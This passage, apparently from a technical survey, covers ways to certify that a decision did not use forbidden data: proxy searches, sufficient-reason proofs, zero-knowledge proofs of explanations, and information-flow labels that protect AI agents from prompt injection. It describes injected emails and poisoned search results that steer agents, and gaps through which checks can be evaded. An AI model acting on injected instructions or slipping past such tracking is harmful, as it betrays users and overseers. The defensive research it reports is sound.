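The proof needs only three yes-or-no variables. Let Z be 1 for pregnant customers and X be 1 for customers with an odd account number. Each is 1 with probability one half, independently of the other. The database stores a code Y, which is 1 when exactly one of X and Z is 1. A program reads Y and Z and sends an advert if exactly one of them is 1. Changing Z alone changes the result, so by condition 1 the program uses pregnancy.

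Suppose the program now calculates Y from X and Z instead of looking it up. Conditions 2 and 3 imply that it still uses pregnancy. But its formula is now "X exclusive-or Z exclusive-or Z", and the two Zs cancel, leaving X. Since Z no longer has any effect, removing it does not change the verdict, by condition 3. The resulting program sends adverts to customers with odd account numbers. Condition 4 implies that this program does not use pregnancy, which contradicts the earlier verdict that it does.

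Datta and colleagues therefore judge the program as written, counting a step as proxy use even if a differently written program would give the same answers without it. This makes it possible to identify the offending line, but a dishonest bank could try to rewrite its program so that no single step reveals the inference. They assume that the operator supplies accurate information and does not try to evade detection, which is not a safe assumption for most certificates.

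### Search, judgment and repair

The search algorithm goes through every step in the program, uses a sample of people to calculate the step's strength and influence, and reports the steps above both thresholds. It provably finds every instance that the method's way of dividing up programs allows. The repair algorithm replaces all or part of a reported step with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least.

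In one test, researchers trained a decision tree on census records of about 48,000 people to predict who had a high income, leaving out marital status, the forbidden information. The search found that the tree was using a "relationship" entry that was nearly equivalent to marital status. When they deleted this entry and retrained, the new tree contained a different proxy, which combined age, sex and investment losses. Something similar happened when designers deleted gendered concepts from an image classifier. The repair algorithm removed the decision tree's new proxy and left most of the tree unchanged.

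A program cannot decide which proxies are acceptable, so the method leaves that decision to a person or committee, which the researchers call an oracle. They acted as the oracle themselves in three further simulations.

| Purpose of the model | Forbidden information | Step that the search found | The researchers' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising contraceptives | Religion | Low level of education | Potentially concerning |
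| Finding pupils who need help | Alcohol use | Little time spent studying | Acceptable, because study time affects grades |
| Advertising credit cards | Health | Number of children | Possibly inappropriate |
| Advertising credit cards | Health | Income below a set level | Justifiable |

These judgments resemble the classification of routes in path-specific definitions, but each concerns a particular step in a particular program. A companion paper, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), adds that American law does not treat voluntary attributes such as hairstyle as proxies, even when they correlate strongly with race. The search does not reveal why a step is in the program, so it could not settle whether a lender intended a proxy, as federal credit law now requires.

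To check that the search works, the researchers hid a tree that predicted alcohol use at various positions inside a tree that predicted grades. The search found it every time. Repairing the combined tree reduced its accuracy more when the hidden tree had more influence.

The method has so far handled linear models, decision trees, collections of trees and lists of rules. Neural networks would need new techniques, because written out in this form they are far too large to search. Even in the models it handles, the search can miss many weak proxies that together have a strong effect. Facebook's advertising tool probably reconstructed gender from such proxies. The method also requires data on the protected attribute, so an auditor may have to infer who is pregnant to check that the retailer did not do the same. Datta and colleagues consider this justified because the auditor's purpose is different.

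### Reasons that guarantee a decision

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, use logic to connect explanations with exclusion claims. They define a sufficient reason as a minimal set of facts about an applicant that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are, and a decision can have several. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features could reverse it, and prove that a decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature.

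If at least one sufficient reason contains no protected feature, changing the protected features does not affect that reason, so the decision stays the same. If every sufficient reason contains a protected feature, the applicant's unprotected features cannot guarantee the decision by themselves, so some change to the protected features would reverse it.

Their example is a college that admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one of three other conditions, which are passing the entrance exam, being male, or coming from a rich town. Sex and home town are protected. Bob is a man from a rich town who has good grades but failed the exam. He has two sufficient reasons for admission, "good grades and male" and "good grades and rich town". Both contain a protected feature, so his admission is biased. Changing only his sex or only his home town would not reveal this, because he would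 still be admitted on the other. An auditor who reruns files therefore has to change the protected entries together as well as separately.

Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. One sufficient reason for her admission is "good grades and passed the exam", which certifies that neither her sex nor her home town was needed. Her other sufficient reason, "good grades and rich town", shows that the college's rule is still biased. By a second theorem, a classifier makes a biased decision about somebody if and only if a protected feature appears in a sufficient reason for at least one of its decisions.

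Here a statement of reasons can prove that an input was not used, which an explanation bottleneck generally cannot do for the whole system. In the earlier hiring example, "14-month career gap" is not a sufficient reason for rejecting the woman, because the system accepted a man with the same gap. The only sufficient reason for her rejection is "woman with a long career gap", which includes her gender.

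The list of reasons must be complete before anyone can call a decision biased. Some older algorithms omit logically redundant reasons, and an omitted reason may be the only one without a protected feature. Darwiche and Hirth avoid this by converting the classifier into a special kind of logical circuit, from which they can compute all the reasons together in time proportional to the circuit's size. In practice, the conversion is the limiting step, and it is possible only for some classifiers, including certain types of neural network.

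The test still misses proxies. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems*, extend it with background knowledge about which combinations of features occur in real people. In their German credit data, no woman was both single and borrowing to buy a car. The explanation for one man's rating as a good risk included that he was single and wanted a car. It did not mention gender, but it could apply only to men, so they count it as a factor of proxy discrimination. They call a decision biased if every explanation for it either names the protected feature or fits only one group.

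They also prove that wherever such a proxy exists, someone can construct two models that agree on every real person, only one of which is biased under the original definition. The models differ only on people who do not exist, such as single women buying cars in a population that has none. A bank could therefore pass the original test by changing how its model treats applicants who do not exist.

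The extension depends heavily on the background knowledge. A single counterexample, one unmarried woman with a car loan, would remove the rule that made Yahya's explanation suspect. A neighbourhood that matches race 90% of the time would not count as a proxy, because the definition requires certainty. Sonna and Grastien's conclusion that Yahya received his rating primarily because of his gender seems too strong. Being single and buying a car might matter to a lender for other reasons, and the data contain no comparable women against whom to check this.

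### Tying the certificate to the model in use

All these analyses require access to the model, which a bank may refuse to give its customers. An outside auditor could examine it confidentially, but the bank could then switch to another model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with the cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs introduced earlier.

The bank publishes a commitment to the model's weights. The network's general design is public, and so are the explanation method's settings, unless the bank commits to those too. Each customer then receives a decision, an explanation and a proof that the explanation came from the committed model by the agreed method. This prevents the bank from using one model to decide and another to explain, or from adjusting the settings until the explanation looks harmless.

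The explanation method is LIME, which generates artificial files similar to the customer's, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the answers. The weights show roughly how much each feature matters for files like hers. Proving every step of this calculation would be slow, so Yadav and colleagues instead prove that the final weights are the best fit. They tested the system on random forests and two-layer neural networks. For the networks, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce on a large server and 0.12 seconds to check, and was at most 13 kilobytes.

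The proof establishes that the bank computed the explanation correctly, but a correct LIME explanation can still fail to show that a decision used an attribute. Suppose the bank follows the coin rule, with the toss recorded in the file. If LIME's artificial files contain every combination of group and toss equally often, the best-fitting weighted sum gives both a weight of zero. The bank could prove that it computed this explanation correctly, even though changing the applicant's group would reverse every decision. Yadav and colleagues leave designing explanation methods that resist manipulation to future work.

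*FairProof*, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, suits exclusion claims better because it proves a statement about the sensitive feature. A bank could also let an auditor run a static analysis on the committed model and publish the result. The bank would then prove to each customer that her decision came from that model. In any of these arrangements, the bank could still enter false data about her, and no proof about the model would reveal it.

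### Comparison with an explanation bottleneck

| Method | What the checker needs | Claim it supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of no direct use | The model's weights | The named inputs cannot change the answer in the analysed region | Proxies that nobody named; regions not analysed |
| Search for proxy use | The program, representative data that include the attribute, and an honest operator | No single step exceeds the chosen thresholds | Many weak proxies acting together; disguised steps |
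| Sufficient reasons | The classifier in logical form and, for proxies, background knowledge | This decision would stand whatever the protected features were | Imperfect proxies |
| Commitment and zero-knowledge proof | The published commitment and the proof | The explanation came from the committed model by the agreed method | Whatever the explanation method misses |
| Explanation bottleneck | The system's wiring, and a sample of explanations with the attribute recorded | The predictor received only the explanation, which reveals a limited amount about the attribute | How the explanation writer used the attribute in an individual case |

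For a small model that scores application forms, a direct proof gives a stronger guarantee than an explanation bottleneck. It covers the whole path from the form to the decision and needs no data on applicants' sex or race. Adding an explanation writer would only create another component to check.

The bottleneck's advantage is that an engineer can check the wiring of a system of any size, including one built from language models that no verifier can yet analyse. A bank could combine the approaches by having a language model fill in a short form from the applicant's letters and records, and a small network make the decision from the form. An auditor could then prove that the network ignores a given field or, if the bank used a decision tree instead of the network, search the tree for proxies. The proof would not cover how the language model fills in the form.

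## AI agents that label their data and track where it flows

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading a file or sending an email. No verifier can yet prove which inputs such a model ignores, but engineers can control the ordinary program that passes data between the model and its tools. Here the forbidden information is a document or message that must not influence an action. It may be a secret that outsiders should not learn, or a stranger's email that should not direct the agent. Attackers can direct an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent was only meant to read.

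### How labels work

Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, attaches a label to every piece of data. Whatever a program produces from labelled data inherits the labels of its sources. Before each action, the system checks the labels against a policy and allows the action, blocks it or asks a person to decide.

A confidentiality label can be a list of the people who may read the data. Only someone who may read both sources may read a result that combines them, so for a result z made from x and y,

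readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

An integrity label records whether the data come from a trusted source, and a single untrusted source makes the result untrusted.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an assistant that answers Alex's emails. Priya has emailed Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has also emailed Alex. Once the assistant has read both emails, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it may not reply to Marco without asking.

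Most of these systems cannot determine which parts of the input a language model used, so they assume it used everything. A label on a result therefore shows only that a document with that label might have influenced it. The absence of a label is stronger evidence that no such document did, provided the tracking covers every route the data can take.

### A confidential file and a meeting

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a planner that carries out the model's requests and controls what the model sees. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread, or have a separate model that has no tools process it. It can also open the variable, which adds the label to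 the conversation and to everything the model writes afterwards.

Suppose Dana tells her assistant to read a reorganisation plan and, if the plan cuts Omar's team, to send him a meeting invitation she has drafted. Only Dana and Ruth may read the plan.

1. Dana's request is trusted and public, so the conversation starts without restrictions.
2. The assistant fetches the draft, labelled {Dana, Omar}, and the plan, labelled {Dana, Ruth}. FIDES stores both in variables.
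3. The model opens the plan to see whether it cuts Omar's team. The conversation's label becomes {Dana, Ruth}.
4. If the model now writes its own invitation, the text inherits that label. A policy that sends data only to permitted readers blocks it, even if the text is just "Coffee on Friday?".
5. If the model sends Dana's draft by its variable name instead, the draft keeps the label {Dana, Omar}. The policy checks the label of what the assistant is sending, and lets it through.

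The assistant sent the invitation only because of the plan, although nothing from the plan appears in it. If Omar knows what Dana asked for, he can work out that his team faces cuts. Sending the invitation is an implicit flow, in which an action reveals the data that led to it. Copying a line of the plan into the invitation would have been an explicit flow, in which the data itself is sent.

### What the FIDES proof covers

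Costa and colleagues show that their method can enforce explicit secrecy, which excludes explicit flows but not implicit ones. Take a single run, and let g be the combined effect of its tool calls on stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that, whenever two sets of stored data d₁ and d₂ agree on everything public,

g(d₁) and g(d₂) also agree on everything public

The definition varies the secret but keeps the sequence of tool calls fixed. Here, whatever Omar may see counts as public. If the run above is replayed with a plan that spares his team, it still sends the draft, so Omar sees the same thing and explicit secrecy holds. Under noninterference, the security definition introduced earlier, the assistant would decide again. It would then send nothing, so Omar would see a difference and noninterference would fail.

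Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for agents. After an agent had called a tool that may read secrets, enforcing noninterference would essentially bar it from calling any tool that may write public data. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for smartphones, also settle for a weaker guarantee. This is sensible for preventing theft, because a thief learns little from the order in which an agent calls its tools. But the weaker guarantee does not support an exclusion claim about the plan, which determined whether Omar received an invitation.

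For consequential actions, FIDES can apply a stricter policy that requires both the contents of a tool call and the decision to make it to come from trusted data. Under this policy, a stranger's email cannot trigger a payment, but it can prevent one, because the agent loses permission to pay after reading it. A bank could therefore certify that the email did not cause a payment, but not that it had no effect.

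The design also allows an exception for short answers. If the separate model can answer only yes or no, a policy can accept the answer despite its untrusted source, because it carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction. However, one bit from the plan was enough to decide whether to invite Omar.

### Security and usefulness in tests

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent using GPT-4o, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies switched on. Three attacks on FIDES counted as successes under the benchmark's own scoring, but the researchers discounted them after inspection. The kinds of case they discount include attacks that change the wording of a text without changing the agent's actions or breaching confidentiality.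 Discounting these is fair in a security test, but a changed text would refute a claim that the attacker's message had no influence.

They also labelled as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks target. The test therefore shows that the policies work when the labels are right, but not that a company would label the right fields. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

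| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four settings, compared with 42% for the basic agent under the same policies and 84% for the basic agent without them. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent under policies grew from 8 to 16 points. Some of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, and a rule against letting untrusted files direct payments has to block that.

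### A proof that covers the agent's choices

Garby and colleagues prove a stronger property for agents written in the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language they designed. The language labels every value, the conversation with the model and the program's current position. When a program branches on a secret, everything it does inside the branch inherits the secret's label.

A tracker can easily miss information that leaks through a program's branches. Suppose a program starts with a public variable "rich" set to true, and changes it to false if a secret bank balance is low. If the tracker labels only the changes it observes, it does nothing when the balance is high, so "rich" stays public and reveals that the balance is not low. Garby and colleagues found a leak of this kind in CaMeL, another system that protects agents with labels. Their language prevents it by stopping any program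 that would change less restricted data, such as a public conversation, inside a branch that depends on a secret. This also stops some harmless programs.

Their main theorem compares two starting states that differ only in data an observer may not see. It guarantees that the observer sees the same outcomes with the same probabilities, apart from differences that unfinished runs could explain. Write μ₀(q) and μ₁(q) for the probabilities of a visible outcome q from the two states. Each set may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish. The theorem states that there is a single set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, such that for every outcome q

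μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q)

Suppose that with one version of the plan, Omar receives an invitation in 50% of runs and none in 40%, and the other 10% never finish. With any other version, his chance of an invitation can be at most 60%. If every run finishes whichever version is in the file, the probabilities must be the same for every version.

The theorem does not rule out leaks through unfinished runs, including runs that a policy stops. If the assistant tries to invite Omar only when the plan cuts his team, the language can stop that run, but anyone who can see whether the run finished may still learn whether the plan includes that cut. One such leak reveals at most one bit, but the problem becomes serious when a program can retry freely and reveal another bit each time. Garby and colleagues found this possible in CaMeL because its retry loop was outside the tracked code. Their own agent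 keeps its retries inside the language.

The proof assumes that the model's replies depend only on the conversation it receives, so it does not cover a model that retains the plan from elsewhere. It also treats data sources and tools as part of the program, but a real mail server is outside the program. For the theorem to protect a real secret, developers must also label every source correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool. The proof assistant Lean has checked both the theorem and its connection to the interpreter that runs the agents, so any gap is more likely to be in these assumptions than in the mathematics.

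Useful agents also need exceptions to these rules, so the language has an "endorse" command that relabels untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that this cannot weaken the protection of secrets. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent using GPT-5.2 completed 75% of runs, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its policies on, though the margins of error were about 19 and 27 points. Across three models, the agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment based on a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the agent blocked this attack, but its completion rate with one of the models fell from 75% to 62.5%. Once an agent has endorsed a file, nobody can certify that the file did not influence the payment.

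### Hidden influence in selectors and agents

The hiring selector described earlier also concealed gender through implicit flow, by marking career gaps for women and promotions for men. The predictor never received the gender entry, just as Omar never received the plan, because in both cases the forbidden item affected only the choice of what to send.

A tracker that follows implicit flows would expose both. It would attach a "gender" label to everything the selector marked, because the selector had read the gender entry, and a strict policy would then stop the predictor from using any of it. That would be correct, but the employer would have no working system. As before, redacting the entry before the selector reads it avoids the problem. For an agent, leaving a document in an unopened variable has the same effect, and a log showing that the model never opened the plan is better evidence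 of non-use than a search of its messages.

Auditors can also look for implicit flows after an agent has acted. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a poisoned search result that leads an agent to send its research to an attacker instead of running some code. The paper's tool tests whether the agent would still have taken the action if the search result had been neutral. In 400 scenarios covering this and other kinds of flow, its F1 score was 0.928, against 0.522 for a baseline modelled on FIDES. It still missed 6.5% of the flows, so it is more useful for investigating an incident than for certifying that no flow occurred.

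### Systems available in 2026

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes FIDES as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that if a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats that tool's data as trusted and public. That default makes the feature easier to adopt, but one forgotten label can invalidate a certificate. *APPA* (2026) handles missing labels more safely by keeping a list of the sources whose labels are still unknown.

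*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) has the model write a complete plan before any tool runs. A checker then follows the labels through the plan, including both sides of every branch. It would reject Dana's request because the invitation depends on the confidential file. The check happens before the assistant reads the file, so the rejection reveals nothing about its contents. No attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but the label checks reduced task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate tasks depend on outside data.

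An agent can need fewer human approvals if it chooses more carefully which exceptions to request. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) extends FIDES so that the model takes the policies into account when it plans, which reduced the number of human approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. For example, if an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions, but the whole email can then influence everything the agent does afterwards.

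Another approach, used by *GIF* (2026), is to estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output, and to drop a part's label when it can certify that no information flowed from that part to the output. This guarantee is local, based on how the output responds to small changes in the input, so it does not establish what the output would have been with an entirely different document.

### Why labels suit documents better than race or sex

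A withheld document normally enters an agent through a tool call, so a program can label it on arrival and make every copy inside the system keep the label. An applicant's sex has no single point of entry, because even if a bank labelled the sex field, proxies for sex elsewhere in the file would arrive unlabelled. If the bank labelled all the proxies too, almost any decision based on the file would inherit the label, and the policy would block it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this as label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and tracking becomes useless.

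Labels record where data came from, not what it means, so forbidden information can get past them even when it starts in a document. If Ruth retypes a line of the plan in an email to Dana and Omar, the email's label will allow Omar to read it, and the assistant can use that line in a message to him. The tracker would correctly report that the file had no influence, although its contents did. An organisation has some chance of finding such copies when only two people have seen the plan, but much less chance of finding every combination of details that reveals an applicant's sex.
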